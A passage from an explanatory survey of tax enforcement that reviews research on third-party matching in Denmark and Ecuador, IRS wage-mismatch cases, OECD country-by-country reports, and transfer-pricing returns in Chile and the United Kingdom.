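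The working-paper version of *Unwilling or unable to cheat?* puts the evasion rate in Denmark at 0.3% for income that third parties reported and 37% for income that only the taxpayer reported. Third parties reported 95% of all income, so these figures imply that Danes hid about 2% of their income and that nearly nine-tenths of the hidden income came from the other 5%. NBER's summary of the research, *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark* (2010), attributes the low overall rate more to the difficulty of cheating than to moral reluctance.

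Random selection makes these rates representative of Danish taxpayers. But whether third parties reported a person's income was not random, so some of the gap could still come from differences between the people who earn each kind of income. The letters are better evidence on that point. Kleven and colleagues found that both the letters and earlier audits led people to report more of their own income, and that letters stating a higher chance of an audit had a larger effect. If Danes had misreported their unmatched income only out of carelessness or confusion, the stated chance of an audit probably would not have mattered so much.

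A tax authority with few auditors should use software to check the lines of a return that are matched against third-party reports, and assign its auditors to the other lines. Auditors who check a Danish employee's salary will almost never find anything.

### Matched revenue and new costs in Ecuador

Danish taxpayers were used to third-party reporting, but Ecuador's tax authority was using it on a large scale for the first time. *Dodging the Taxman* (Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal, 2017) studies almost 8,000 notices that the authority sent to companies in 2011 and 2012 about returns they had already filed for 2008 to 2010. Companies in Ecuador had to list their purchases from each supplier in order to deduct them for value added tax. The authority added up what all of a company's customers reported buying from it, together with card payments, exports and bank interest, to get a minimum figure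 for its revenue. If the company had declared less, it could receive a notice asking for a corrected return.

Only 10% to 20% of the companies filed one. The authority had sent the notices by email to save money, and some never arrived. More importantly, the authority could legally prosecute a company for ignoring a notice only if an official had delivered the notice by hand.

The companies that did respond followed the notices closely. In the rounds for 2009 and 2010, the notice stated the authority's figure, and more than a third of the companies that filed corrections declared exactly that amount. Companies that raised their reported revenue added an average of 93 cents for each dollar of discrepancy. The notices for 2008 had mentioned a discrepancy without giving its size, and companies added only 36 cents per dollar, apparently because they underestimated how much the authority knew.

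But for every extra dollar of revenue, companies also declared an extra 96 cents of costs. In a sample notice, the company had declared $190,500 in revenue and the authority's figure was $255,300, a difference of $64,800. A company responding in the average way would add about $60,300 in revenue and $57,900 in costs, leaving $2,400 more profit. Ecuadorian companies must share 15% of profit with their employees, so at a tax rate of 25%, the government would collect about $500 in extra tax. It would have collected about $13,800 if the company had accepted the full discrepancy and left its costs unchanged.

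Some of the added costs may have been real. A company that hides a sale may also hide what it spent on the goods, since declaring large costs against small revenue would attract attention. Carrillo and colleagues still think at least some were invented. Companies most often added to "Other Administrative Costs", which the authority found hard to check, and the additions matched the new revenue too closely to be corrections of honest mistakes. The study had no formal control group, but companies that received no notice hardly ever amended their old returns, so the notices almost certainly caused the changes.

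If every company notified about 2009 and 2010 had accepted the authority's figure and changed nothing else, the government would have gained $193 million. Companies that filed corrections accounted for about $23 million of that potential gain, but the notices brought in about $2 million. Most of the shortfall came from companies that did not respond, and most of the rest came from the added costs that other companies reported in their corrections.

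Cross-checking prevents misreporting on the line it covers, at least up to the amount that third parties report, but companies then misreport other lines instead. The tax authority could have challenged the new costs, but only through the expensive audits that matching was supposed to replace. Carrillo and colleagues suggest allowing companies to deduct only costs that are easy to verify. This would stop companies from deducting false costs, but it would overtax those with genuine costs that they cannot document.

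Matching works well for wages partly because an employee has few other lines on the return to alter. Still, the IRS projects that Americans wrongly claimed $48 billion in tax credits for 2022, more than five times the tax lost on understated wages. No one knows whether people would claim fewer false credits if they could hide their wages.

### False agreement and honest mismatches

Matching can't detect a false figure that both parties report. Suppose the employer in TIGTA's example had paid $37,000 of its wages in cash and left them off the W-2s too. The forms would have agreed, and the employer and its staff could have shared at least $5,661 in unpaid payroll taxes. The staff would have lost some pension rights, but a 25-year-old worker might consider that worthwhile.

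A buyer and a seller usually have opposing interests, because the buyer can deduct a payment that the seller would like to hide. Carrillo and colleagues found a weakness in this arrangement in Ecuador, where officials told them that the tax authority considered a company's profit as a share of its revenue when choosing whom to audit. A company can keep that share high and still pay little tax by underreporting both its revenue and its costs. In 26% of filings, companies declared lower costs than their suppliers' reports and import records implied. Many of them owed no tax anyway and had little to gain from declaring all their costs, but 5% of filings by companies that did owe tax also declared lower costs than the records implied. A buyer that doesn't want to declare all its purchases has less reason to insist on a receipt, and without one, both companies can leave the sale out of their records.

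Honest reports can also differ because they measure different things. In *CP2000 Notice*, the tax lawyer Sam Brotman describes share sales that a broker reports without the purchase price, so the IRS's matching treats the entire proceeds as profit. Someone who bought shares for $9,000, sold them for $10,000 and reported the $1,000 gain would appear to have hidden $9,000 of income. According to Brotman, the IRS charges the tax proposed in its notice if the taxpayer does not reply, so an honest person who misses the notice can end up paying tax on money they never made. In Ecuador, by contrast, dishonest companies could safely ignore a notice.

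Timing can also make records disagree. If a client posts a cheque on 30 December and the consultant receives it in January, they may record the payment in different years. Reports can also arrive, or become ready to use, too late to stop a refund. TIGTA identified 1.4 million returns with wages that did not match the W-2s and that the IRS had not reviewed before it released refunds in February 2017. Those taxpayers received about $8.2 billion.

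### Discrepancies that nobody pursued

Excluding employers already in bankruptcy or under investigation, among others, the IRS had 137,272 cases for tax year 2013 in which an employer had filed a return but appeared to have underreported tax. TIGTA found that the IRS worked only 23,184 of these cases, or 17%. For an employer that cares only about average gains and losses, a 17% chance of having to pay deters underreporting only if the penalty is nearly five times the unpaid tax. Few employers would have known the odds, but those that got away with underreporting one year had reason to try again.

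Of the cases the IRS worked, 81% led to a tax assessment, and in most of the others the employer supplied missing or corrected forms. The IRS had picked its cases at random from a group it could handle with automated letters. By comparison, 53% of the corporate audits in DAS's scoring bands led to any change. The two programmes deal with very different taxpayers, but a mismatch is strong evidence that something needs correcting.

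Picking cases at random wasted some of this advantage. The average assessment was over $22,000 for one common type of case and about $600 for another. TIGTA calculated that the IRS could have assessed $128 million instead of $61 million from the same number of cases by choosing the more valuable types. IRS researchers had recommended this in 2006. Managers replied that spreading the work across many kinds of employer encourages more of them to comply. That is a reasonable argument for some random selection, but the IRS was drawing only from cases suited to automated letters, so many kinds of employer had no chance of being picked.

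TIGTA estimated the potential tax in the 114,088 remaining cases at more than $7 billion, probably far more than the IRS could have collected. Among the largest unworked cases, those of the $22,000 type had an average discrepancy of about $408,000. Managers attributed some of the large discrepancies to a filing practice whose details TIGTA redacted from the published report. If the remaining cases had yielded as much on average as the worked ones, they would have produced about $300 million in assessments. That is more than 100 times the $2.7 million that TIGTA estimated it would cost to work them all, using 55 full-time staff.

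The IRS had instead cut the staff on these cases from 57 in fiscal 2013 to 14 in 2016. Over the same period it increased the staff on the opposite mismatch, where an employer has reported more wages to the IRS than to the Social Security Administration, from 57 to 68. Those cases affect workers' pensions, and the settlement of a 1988 lawsuit required the IRS to work every one. They produced penalties, but a good deal of the effort was wasted. For tax year 2011, 41% ended without a penalty, and the IRS later cancelled $94 million of the $550 million it had imposed. In *The Combined Annual Wage Reporting Program Continues to Impose a Burden*, the National Taxpayer Advocate, whose office represents taxpayers within the IRS, blamed some unnecessary penalties on the agency's slowness in answering employers' letters.

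In 2017 the IRS agreed to prioritize the most valuable underreporting cases, but TIGTA found that a programming error had kept the agency from selecting them for tax year 2017. The IRS worked 21,372 cases for that year and assessed $58.8 million, slightly less than it had four years earlier. About 32% of its tax examiners, who do this kind of work, left between January 2025 and January 2026, according to Accounting Today.

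## Country-by-country reports and transfer-pricing files

Matching two parties' reports of a payment works when the parties have different interests, but companies in the same group do not. A multinational's factory in one country and its sales company in another will both record the price that head office set for a shipment, so their filings will agree even if no outsider would have paid that price.

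### Prices inside a group

Transfer pricing means setting the prices that companies in the same group charge each other. Suppose a group makes a machine for €60 in a country that taxes profit at 10%, and sells it for €100 through a subsidiary in a country that taxes profit at 30%. The group earns €40 per machine whatever the factory charges the subsidiary. If the factory charges €80, each company earns €20 and the group pays €8 in tax. If it charges €95, the factory earns €35, the subsidiary earns €5, and the tax falls to €5.

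Tax authorities generally judge the prices that companies in a group charge each other by the arm's-length principle, which requires those prices to match what unrelated companies would have charged. If a factory charges a subsidiary in its group €95 for a machine that it sells to independent distributors for €80, the subsidiary's tax authority can add the excess €15 to the subsidiary's profit and, at a 30% tax rate, collect another €4.50. A comparable price is much harder to find for a patent or a brand that the group has never licensed to an outsider.

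The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries that drafts international tax standards, estimated in 2015 that profit shifting and related tax avoidance cost governments 4% to 10% of their corporate tax revenue. It also published a standard that year for the documents multinationals must prepare about their internal prices.

### Three documents for three purposes

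The standard consists of a master file about the whole group, a local file about one country's transactions, and a country-by-country report with figures for every country where the group operates.

| | Master file | Local file | Country-by-country report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contents | The group's business, pricing policies, financing, patents and brands, and main internal agreements | The local company's transactions with the rest of the group, and the reasons for their prices | Revenue, profit, tax, capital, staff and assets in each country, plus a list of companies |
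| Who provides it | The group, usually through its local company | The local company | The group's ultimate parent |
| How officials get it | Some countries collect it every year, others request it | Some countries collect it every year, others request it | The parent sends it to its own tax authority, which shares it with others |
| What officials can check | Whether it agrees with the group's published accounts and its local files | Contracts, invoices, ledgers and prices between independent companies | The local figures, against local tax returns |

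The local file is the easiest to verify, because the company that prepared it keeps its records in the country and must produce them on request. It includes an analysis of what each party to a transaction does and a comparison with independent companies. An official can challenge the choice of comparison companies without relying on what the group reports about its foreign operations. The master file helps the official understand a transaction, but much of it describes strategy, and even an accurate description may not show that a price is fair.

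The United States requires only the country-by-country report. The IRS's guide for examiners, *Country-by-Country (CbC) Report in the Transfer Pricing Risk Analysis Process* (2022), explains that American law already leads companies to prepare similar pricing documentation. Companies keep this documentation until an examiner requests it, and then have 30 days to hand it over.

The country-by-country report applies only to multinational groups with annual revenue of at least €750 million in the European Union or $850 million in the United States. That threshold excludes roughly 85% to 90% of multinational groups. The report has three tables. The first has a row for each country and ten columns of figures, the second lists every company in the group and ticks its main activities, and the third is free text in which the group can explain anything unusual.

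A parent company typically has 12 months from the end of its financial year to file the report. Its tax authority must then send the report to the other countries where the group operates within 15 months of the year's end (18 months in the first year of the scheme). A group whose financial year is the calendar year has to file its 2025 report by 31 December 2026, and foreign authorities should receive it by 31 March 2027, more than two years after a transaction made in January 2025.

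### From nineteen indicators to a shortlist

The OECD's *Country-by-Country Reporting* (2017), a handbook for tax officials, lists 19 indicators to look for in these reports. Two, a small presence in the country and activities that carry little risk, mainly help officials drop groups from further review. Most of the others point to possible profit shifting, though the OECD also gives innocent explanations for them.

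| Warning sign | How to find it | A possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| High profit, little activity | Profit per employee, or profit divided by tangible assets | Machinery that the accounts value at almost nothing because it is old |
| High profit, little tax | Tax accrued divided by profit | Tax relief on new equipment |
| Most revenue comes from the group | Related-party revenue divided by total revenue | A factory that supplies only its sister companies |
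| Real activity, persistently low profit | Profit divided by revenue over several years | Support work that needs many staff and earns little |
| Patents held far from research and production | The activity boxes in the second table | One company manages all the patents and charges a fair price |
| Tax paid stays below tax accrued | The two tax columns over several years | Losses carried forward from earlier years |
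| Revenue with no country of tax residence | The row for "stateless" companies | A partnership whose partners pay the tax elsewhere |

An official can judge whether a country's figures are high or low by comparing them with the rest of the same group, a typical group in the same industry, or the country's own figures from earlier years. Comparisons within the group are the easiest because all the figures come from one report, but wages and competition differ between countries. For an industry comparison, the authority has to build a benchmark, and the report does not include the group's industry. Comparisons with earlier years can reveal a sudden move of profit or patents, but exchange rates and inflation can also change the figures. The OECD advises against comparing one group directly with another because they may use different accounting sources and business models.

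Several indicators together are more persuasive than one. In the handbook's fictional example, a consumer-goods group operates in 26 countries. Its sales and manufacturing companies in the Asia-Pacific region earn profit margins of 3% to 5%, but a purchasing company in Country U earns 58%, and a company in Country Z that seems to handle marketing or distribution earns 29%. Both get at least 95% of their revenue from the rest of the group and pay unusually little tax. The group appears to have no factories or sales operations in either country. The two companies' margins rose from one year to the next while those of the region's other operating companies fell. Officials in the other countries would have good reason to ask what their local companies were paying these two companies for.

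A tax authority should pursue a warning sign only if it affects its own country. Suppose a multinational reports strange-looking profit in another country. If the local subsidiary has no dealings with that country and nothing else suggests that profit has left the authority's own country, the authority has no claim on the profit reported abroad.

Spain expected to receive more than 800 reports and planned to screen them by computer. A small team would then remove false alarms, decide whether to ask the company for its master and local files, and refer some cases for audit. The Netherlands planned to select reports by the group's size in the country, the amount of tax at risk and the chance of success, which comes close to ranking cases by expected revenue. Specialists would then consult the local inspector before approaching the company.

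However, the OECD wrote the handbook before any group had filed a report. The handbook's indicators come from economic reasoning and experience with other records, and they have no fixed cut-offs or weights. The IRS's score for individual tax returns, by contrast, is based on thousands of random audits. Nobody could know in 2017 what share of groups with high profit per employee were breaking the rules. The OECD expected countries to revise their methods as they learned.

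### How an IRS examiner uses the report

The IRS guide has six steps. Examiners can use the report when deciding whether to audit a company, or afterwards when deciding what to examine.

1. The examiner assesses whether prices within the group could be moving income out of the United States, for example through cheap sales to a foreign subsidiary or interest-free loans.
2. The examiner reads the main form, which identifies the parent company and may explain how the group compiled its figures.
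3. The examiner reads the separate schedule for each country, calculates ratios, and compares them with those of other countries, the industry and earlier years.
4. The examiner checks whether the group filed on time and completely, and considers penalties if it did not.
5. If the ratios suggest a problem, the examiner looks for confirmation in organisation charts, ledgers, annual reports, tax returns and the company's pricing documentation.
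6. The examiner follows the confidentiality rules in American law and in the agreements under which countries exchange the reports.

Examiners may ask for the source of a figure if it bears on a tax issue, but the guide repeatedly tells them not to audit the report itself. They also cannot ask the company to reconcile the report with its tax return or accounts. Inspectors can directly test the contents of most other filings in this survey, but here they test the transactions behind the figures. A mistake in a figure may go unnoticed if the figure never leads to an inquiry.

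Failing to file the report is much riskier for a company. Officials can generally audit its tax return until three years after it files the report. If the company has no reasonable excuse, the whole return stays open, including issues unrelated to foreign subsidiaries. A report with materially incomplete or inaccurate figures for foreign companies can have the same consequence, but officials who do not audit the report are less likely to discover an inaccuracy than a missing form.

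### A group with 20 employees and €300 million in profit

A group with 10,000 employees and €500 million in profit might report €300 million of that profit in one low-tax country where it has 20 employees. Its profit per employee there would be €15 million, about 750 times the roughly €20,000 per employee in the rest of the group.

Nearly any risk score would flag this group, and many officials would suspect profit shifting. But the ratio could be correct and the prices fair, so the official needs other records to tell whether the group is shifting profits.

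| Possible explanation | Records to request | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The company owns valuable patents | Master file, purchase contracts, research payroll | It paid a market price for them, or its staff directed the research |
| It lends or insures with its own capital | Loan and insurance contracts, the company's accounts | Its rates match those of independent lenders or insurers |
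| It sold a business at a large gain | Sale contract, reports for other years | The buyer was independent, and profit fell back the next year |
| The profit includes a share of a joint venture | The group's consolidated accounts | The venture's staff are missing from the report because the group does not control it |
| Most of the staff are missing from the count | Contractor invoices, last year's list of companies | Contractors did the work, or the group sold a subsidiary during the year |

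The last row arises from a quirk in the form. If a group sells a subsidiary in November, the report includes the profit the subsidiary earned until then but leaves out its employees. Comparing two years' lists of companies would reveal the sale in minutes.

The report's capital columns allow a rough test of the lending explanation. A company lending its own money at 5% a year needs €6 billion to make €300 million. If the report shows only €200 million in capital and accumulated earnings for that country, lending cannot account for most of the profit.

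Patents take longer to investigate. Suppose a subsidiary in a high-tax country pays the 20-person company €40 million a year to use the group's technology. The official would examine the licence and find out who developed the technology, who paid for the research and who made the important decisions. If independent companies pay €25 million for comparable rights, the authority can add €15 million to the subsidiary's taxable profit. If engineers in the high-tax country did all the research and the group moved the patents abroad for a token sum, the authority would have a larger claim over the price of that transfer.

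The authority may not set a tax bill from the ratio alone. Suppose the high-tax country has 3,000 of the group's employees and €60 million of its profit. Allocating the group's profit by headcount would give that country €150 million, €90 million more than the group reported there. The international agreements forbid such adjustments, and countries must use the reports appropriately to receive them. The OECD requires an authority to support any adjustment with evidence from outside the report. The United States has committed to conceding, in talks with another country's tax authority, any adjustment based solely on such a formula.

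This rule protects companies from a crude calculation, since the number of employees is a poor measure of what a patent or a loan contributes. It also means the report can save an authority time in choosing cases but very little in proving them. The report doesn't list individual transactions, which Chile and the United Kingdom have moved to collect through separate returns.

### Figures that need not add up

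A careful official would first check that the profits in the report add up to the profit in the group's published accounts, but the standard does not require companies to reconcile the two. A group can use consolidated accounts, individual companies' accounts, regulatory filings or internal management records, as long as it uses the same source every year. The American regulations cite the burden of reconciliation as the reason for this flexibility, especially as some accounts may not be final when the group compiles the report.

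Reconciling the report with the group's consolidated accounts would help reveal dividends counted twice as profit. Suppose the 20-person company in the example earned only €150 million itself and received the other €150 million as dividends from the group's factories, which had already reported that money as part of their own €200 million. If the company counts the dividends as profit, the report shows €500 million, but the group really earned €350 million. Consolidated accounts cancel out such payments. Under the IRS guide, revenue in the report excludes dividends from group companies, but the guide mentions no such exclusion for profit. If a company leaves dividends out of revenue but includes them in profit, its profit margin looks far higher than it is.

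Partnerships can also cause double counting. In one of the IRS's examples, a British and a French subsidiary each own half of a Dutch partnership that is not resident anywhere for tax purposes. The American parent reports the partnership's income once as stateless, then again, half under Britain and half under France. If the partnership earns €10 million, the report shows €20 million. An official who sees only the stateless row may think that €10 million has escaped tax, although the two partners may owe tax on all of it.

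Adding up companies by country can hide the pattern officials are looking for. Suppose the 20-person company shares its country with one of the group's factories, which has 2,000 of the 10,000 employees and earns €40 million of the €500 million. The country's profit per employee is then €340 million divided by 2,020, or about €168,000. That is about eight times that of the rest of the group, down from 750 times, although the company's own profit hasn't changed. A group that wanted to avoid attention could place its patent company in a country where it already had a large workforce.

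Related-party revenue is unreliable for a similar reason. It usually includes sales between two group companies in the same country, which may shift no profit abroad. Some parent companies may cancel out these domestic sales before reporting, which makes their figures hard to compare with those of other groups.

A tax authority can check a report without a formal reconciliation by comparing its own country's row with the tax returns it holds. For European banks, it can also use similar figures that the banks publish under a separate law, though the definitions differ. The OECD treats a conflict between the report and information the group gave earlier as a clear reason for further inquiries. But officials may have to find these conflicts by hand, and each authority holds tax returns for only part of the group.

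### What happened to tax rates

Joshi (2020), in *Does Private Country-by-Country Reporting Deter Tax Avoidance and Income Shifting?*, tested whether large multinationals paid more tax once they had to file these reports. The study compared groups on either side of the European revenue threshold and tracked how their tax changed after the rule took effect in 2016. A group with €760 million in revenue has to file and one with €740 million does not, but the two are probably similar in other ways. Effective tax rates, meaning tax as a share of accounting profit, rose by 1 to 2 percentage points among groups that had to file, which is €5 million to €10 million a year for a group with €500 million in profit.

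The evidence that profit shifting fell was weaker. Joshi found signs of a decline only from 2018, when tax authorities first exchanged the reports, and concluded that the effect had so far been limited. A group's effective tax rate can rise without any profit moving between countries, for instance if the group gives up an aggressive deduction at home.

*The Impact of Country-by-Country Reporting on Corporate Tax Avoidance* (Hugger, 2019) also found an increase of about one percentage point, along with less profit shifting by subsidiaries. *Country-by-country reporting and corporate tax avoidance* (Yang, 2022) estimated an increase of about 1.7 points among affected listed companies in China. The European studies share a threshold and cover some of the same groups, so they are not independent tests. The Chinese result is more useful confirmation because it comes from a different tax system.

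Tuinsma, De Witte and colleagues (2023) found in *Effects of Corporate Transparency on Tax Avoidance* that the most aggressive groups with known subsidiaries in tax havens responded only moderately. Most of the increase came from moderately aggressive groups that had kept their tax rates low without such subsidiaries. This is disappointing because the most striking ratios in country-by-country reports pick out havens with large profits and few staff. The most aggressive groups may have responded less because they had more to lose by changing course and had already prepared a legal defence of their prices.

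These studies measure deterrence. *Tax Compliance of Multinationals and Industry Concentration in the European Union* (2025) attributes the improvement in compliance to companies' belief that authorities had become more likely to detect avoidance. Hugger's results fit this explanation because the response was larger among companies whose risk of detection had risen more. But a company that expects officials to use its report well will respond the same way even if they don't. Higher tax rates therefore do not show that the reports helped officials find better cases, and the deterrent effect could fade if companies learn that few audits follow.

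### No count of audits or tax recovered

The largest official figure for additional tax revenue from country-by-country reports is €5.6 billion a year. It comes from the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025), which evaluates the EU's rules on exchanging tax information, and it is an estimate, not a total of the tax that auditors assessed. The Commission says that member states use the data more than before but do not effectively monitor or publish the results. The EU therefore has no published total for audits opened, or tax recovered, because of these reports.

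Officials cannot easily attribute an assessment to a report, partly because they usually combine the report with tax returns, rulings from other countries and their knowledge of the company. An authority could still record whether the report was among the reasons for opening each audit, as the IRS does for audits that began with a particular score.

The benefits probably exceed the costs even if the revenue estimate is far too high. The Commission puts the yearly cost of the whole information-exchange system at €646 million, of which businesses spend €550 million on reporting financial accounts. The rest, including the country-by-country reports, costs at most about €96 million. A tenth of the estimated revenue would still be nearly six times that amount.

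Authorities also have trouble linking some of the data to taxpayers. Member states received information through the first four parts of the system, which include country-by-country reports, and between 5% and 15% of it did not match any taxpayer in their records. Missing or incomplete tax identification numbers were part of the problem for country-by-country reports.

A proposed revision of the EU rules would require member states to supply more statistics and more information about outcomes, according to an accounting firm's summary, BDO's *EU Proposes Recast Directive on Administrative Cooperation (DAC)*. To measure how well the reports select cases, the statistics would need to include audits of groups whose reports had raised no concern.

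## Transaction-level transfer-pricing returns in Chile and the United Kingdom

A country-by-country report can show that a group earns large profits where it employs almost nobody, but not whether payments from the local subsidiary contribute to those profits. To find that out, some tax authorities require companies to report their dealings with the rest of the group. Chile has required a full return of this kind since 2013, and the United Kingdom will require one for accounting periods that begin in 2027 or later.

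### Chile's reform of 2011

Only about 5,500 of Chile's 300,000 incorporated companies are multinationals, but they pay over 60% of the country's corporate income tax. In 2011 the tax authority set up a specialist unit for transfer pricing while Congress debated a new law. The law took effect in 2012, and companies first filed the new returns in 2013.

*The Race Between Tax Enforcement and Tax Planning* (Bustos, Pomeranz and colleagues, 2022, revised January 2026) describes three changes in Chile. Companies had to report every transaction with group companies abroad and the method they had used to price it. The burden of proof moved from the tax authority to companies, which now had to justify their prices. The authority doubled its number of transfer-pricing experts, and transfer-pricing audits rose from 7 in 2010 to an average of 54 a year from 2012 to 2015. Those audits still covered only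 about 1% of multinationals a year, but officials also did desk reviews of many others and opened full audits only where they found warning signs.

By international standards this was a sudden change. One index, based on the opinions of experts at large accounting firms, estimates how risky transfer pricing is for companies in 30 countries. Chile had the second-lowest risk in 2010 and the fourth-highest in 2012.

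### Payments and tax after the reform

The researchers had tax and customs records for 2007 to 2015, covering 2,755 multinationals and 11,333 domestic companies that traded or made payments abroad. They first tested whether the multinationals were shifting profits by comparing each one's payments to group companies in a given country with its payments to unrelated companies there. When a country's tax rate was one percentage point lower, payments to group companies there were about 5% higher, but payments to unrelated companies did not change with the tax rate. An ordinary commercial reason for buying from low-tax countries should have affected both kinds of payment, so the difference suggests profit shifting, though some of it may have been legal tax planning.

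If the reform had reduced profit shifting, payments within groups should have become less sensitive to foreign tax rates. Bustos and colleagues found no such change for royalties, services or interest, or for imported goods where they could link customs records to group companies.

To see whether multinationals paid more tax, the researchers compared them with the domestic companies, adjusting for size and other characteristics. Tax payments in the two groups moved in parallel before the reform. Their domestic sales still moved in parallel afterwards, which makes it less likely that some other shock hid the reform's effect. The estimated effect on corporate tax payments was between −0.18% and +0.58%, depending on how many years they included, and was far from statistically significant. By comparison, another study estimated that profit shifting cost Chile 12% of its corporate tax revenue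 in 2015.

The data end only two years after the first filings, so they may miss revenue from audits that took longer and any deterrent effect those audits later had. But supporters of the reform expected the new rules themselves to change how companies behaved, and there was little sign of that by 2015.

### Twelve times as many advisers

The number of people working on transfer pricing did rise. The heads of the relevant departments at the Big Four accounting firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) said that they had 8 transfer-pricing experts in Chile before the reform and 95 three years after it. Online career profiles show a rise from 9 to 67. The number of other tax consultants did not rise similarly, so this was not a general boom in tax advice. The firms could expand quickly because Chile had adopted international rules that experts from their foreign offices already knew.

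Bustos and colleagues held 20 interviews with consultants, companies' tax staff and government auditors. According to the interviewees, companies first hired consultants to help with the new paperwork. To complete it, the consultants had to map all of a company's dealings with other companies in its group. In doing so, they also found ways for the company to pay less tax, and they sold this advice as a further service.

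One common suggestion was to centralise services. Suppose a Chilean subsidiary buys accounting from a sister company in Spain, computing from one in Germany and marketing from one in Brazil. The group moves all three activities into a single service company in a lower-tax country. The subsidiary then has one payment to report and one price to justify, and more of the group's profit ends up where tax is low. The researchers checked this account against the tax records and found that multinationals did start paying group companies in significantly fewer countries outside tax havens. A restructured group may receive a lower risk score than before, because its return is simpler and better documented.

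The study includes a model of how more reporting can lead to more tax planning. In the model, a company's reported rate of return in a country equals its true rate plus (θ/F)(t̄ − t), where t is the country's tax rate, t̄ is the group's average tax rate, F is the strength of enforcement and θ is the accountants' skill at avoiding detection. Suppose a group has $100 million of capital in Chile with a true return of 15%, and faces a tax rate of 20% there and 15% on average. If θ/F is 1, the group reports a return of 10%, or $10 million of profit instead of $15 million. Doubling enforcement raises the reported profit to $12.5 million. If the group also hires accountants who are twice as skilled, reported profit falls back to $10 million.

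In the model, advisers handle paperwork more cheaply than a company's own accountants, so heavier reporting duties lead more companies to hire them. Stronger enforcement leads fewer companies to do so, because it reduces the tax that planning can save. A reform therefore works best if it adds a lot of enforcement for each additional page of paperwork. Bustos and colleagues conclude from the growth in consulting that Chile's reform added a lot of paperwork and little enforcement.

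This explanation fits the facts, but the researchers built the model partly from the interviews, so the fit isn't an independent test. They also couldn't check whether the companies that hired consultants were the ones that kept shifting profits, because Chilean tax returns don't record whether an outside adviser helped prepare them.

### The form, the law or the auditors

Chile changed its reporting form, its law and its enforcement at nearly the same time, so the study cannot measure the effect of each change separately, though it does contain some suggestive evidence.

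A lack of data was probably not the main obstacle. Before the reform, companies already filed annexes to their tax returns listing the amount of each type of payment abroad, the country and their relationship to the recipient. The researchers used these annexes to measure profit shifting from 2007 onwards, and the authority could have done the same. For royalties, services and interest, the new return mainly added the pricing method. For goods, it added less than one might expect. The annexes gave only total trade with group companies in each country, without products or prices, according to an earlier version of the study, *The Race Between Tax Enforcement and Tax Planning* (Bustos, Pomeranz and colleagues, 2023).

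Enforcement was stronger than before but still limited. The tax authority doubled its number of experts, while the Big Four increased theirs sevenfold or twelvefold, and interviewees described people moving between the authority and the firms. Many thought tax authorities were fighting a losing battle. But one senior consultant considered the new audit team more important than the new law because it could do "intelligent auditing".

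The legal standard may have been the largest problem. Royalties and service payments responded most to tax rates, and they often have no observable market price. Suppose a fair royalty for a brand could be anywhere from 2% to 6% of sales. A subsidiary with $50 million in sales can pay 6%, report the payment truthfully and deduct $2 million more than it would at 2%, which saves $400,000 at a tax rate of 20%. A good risk score would flag this company, but the audit would find nothing to correct. More auditors would help only if they could show that 6% was too high.

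Evidence from other countries is mixed. Bustos and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Lohse and Riedel, which found that European companies' reported earnings were less sensitive to tax rates where countries required transfer-pricing documentation. They also cite research finding that a similar reform in South Africa did not significantly reduce mispricing. Pomeranz and Suárez Serrato (2025), in *Do Transfer Pricing Reforms Lead to a Boom in Tax Consultants?*, studied reforms in Chile, Colombia, Spain and Uruguay and found substantial growth in consulting. This growth therefore seems to be a general result of such reforms, but it is less clear whether they generally fail to raise tax.

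### Why Britain wants another return

Britain has detailed transfer-pricing rules and experienced auditors, but its tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), lacks transaction data that a computer can sort. Groups large enough to file country-by-country reports must also keep a master file and a local file, but they hand these over only on request. Both files are long narratives with no set format. HMRC's consultation document *The International Controlled Transactions Schedule (ICTS)* (2026) describes the existing documents as "neither designed, nor suitable for detailed automated risking at scale".

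The new schedule is an annual electronic return for accounting periods beginning on or after 1 January 2027. HMRC issued the final notice, which contains most of the practical detail, in late November 2026 (White 2026, *HMRC Finalizes Multinational Cross-Border Reporting Rules*). *International Controlled Transactions Schedule (ICTS)*, a guide by the accounting firm BDO, summarises the notice and the final regulations.

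For each group of transactions, a company reports the other party, its country, the type of transaction, and the total income and expense in its accounts. It also reports how it set the price, including the method, the profit measure and the "tested party", which is the company whose profit it compared with that of independent companies. For loans, it gives further details, such as interest rates, balances, guarantees and the use of the money. For a transfer of patents or a business, it may have to report its valuation method and main assumptions.

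These fields would add information that the country-by-country report lacks. If a British subsidiary paid a £40 million licence fee to the company with 20 employees and €300 million in profit, the schedule would show the payment. Software could then pick out every such payment to a country where the group has high profits and few staff.

HMRC can compare the totals with the company's accounts and tax return, which must use the same accounting basis. It would still need evidence from outside the schedule to show that £40 million was too much.

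### Who must file, and what they can leave out

A company has to consider the schedule if it has a transaction of any size with a "non-qualifying territory" (broadly, a country without a suitable tax treaty with Britain), if its income and expenses from transactions with other countries total at least £1 million, or if it has made certain loans averaging at least £50 million. Income and expenses do not offset each other, so a company that receives £600,000 from its group and pays it £600,000 has a total of £1.2 million.

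Even then, the business need not file if all its transactions fall below a second set of thresholds, which depend on its size, and it has applied a recognised pricing method to those transactions. The middle column covers companies that are too small for country-by-country reporting but large enough to need a senior accounting officer who answers for their tax accounts.

| Type of transaction | Groups that file country-by-country reports | Other companies with a senior accounting officer | All other businesses |
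|---|---|---|---|
| Most transactions, including borrowing | £1m | £500,000 | £100,000 |
| Lending (average balance) | £50m | £25m | £5m |
| Certain transfers priced by a valuation, such as patents or a business | £10m | £5m | £1m |

If a company has not applied any pricing method to a transaction, it must report that transaction to HMRC, however small. HMRC therefore learns which companies have never analysed their prices, which is useful for scoring risk. The rule also gives these companies a reason to buy a basic analysis, just as Chilean companies bought help with their paperwork.

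Companies report most transactions that rely on the same price analysis in one entry. HMRC gives the example of a British company that provides computing services to 50 group companies. Under HMRC's 2025 proposal, the company would have filed 50 rows. Under the June 2026 version, it would file one row with details of up to the ten largest counterparties. The final rules keep this approach.

The single row contains an average mark-up, which can hide differences between companies. Suppose the 50 companies use services that cost £100 million to provide, of which the ten largest users account for £20 million. If those ten pay a 5% mark-up and the average for all 50 is 3%, the other 40 pay an average of 2.5%. HMRC could calculate this, but it would have to ask which of the 40 were paying least and whether they were in low-tax countries.

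Grouping may also affect which companies report. For many transactions, the company compares the total for each group of transactions with the threshold, so a large multinational with £1.8 million of similar services might support them with two analyses of £900,000 each and report neither. HMRC would have to find such splits from other records.

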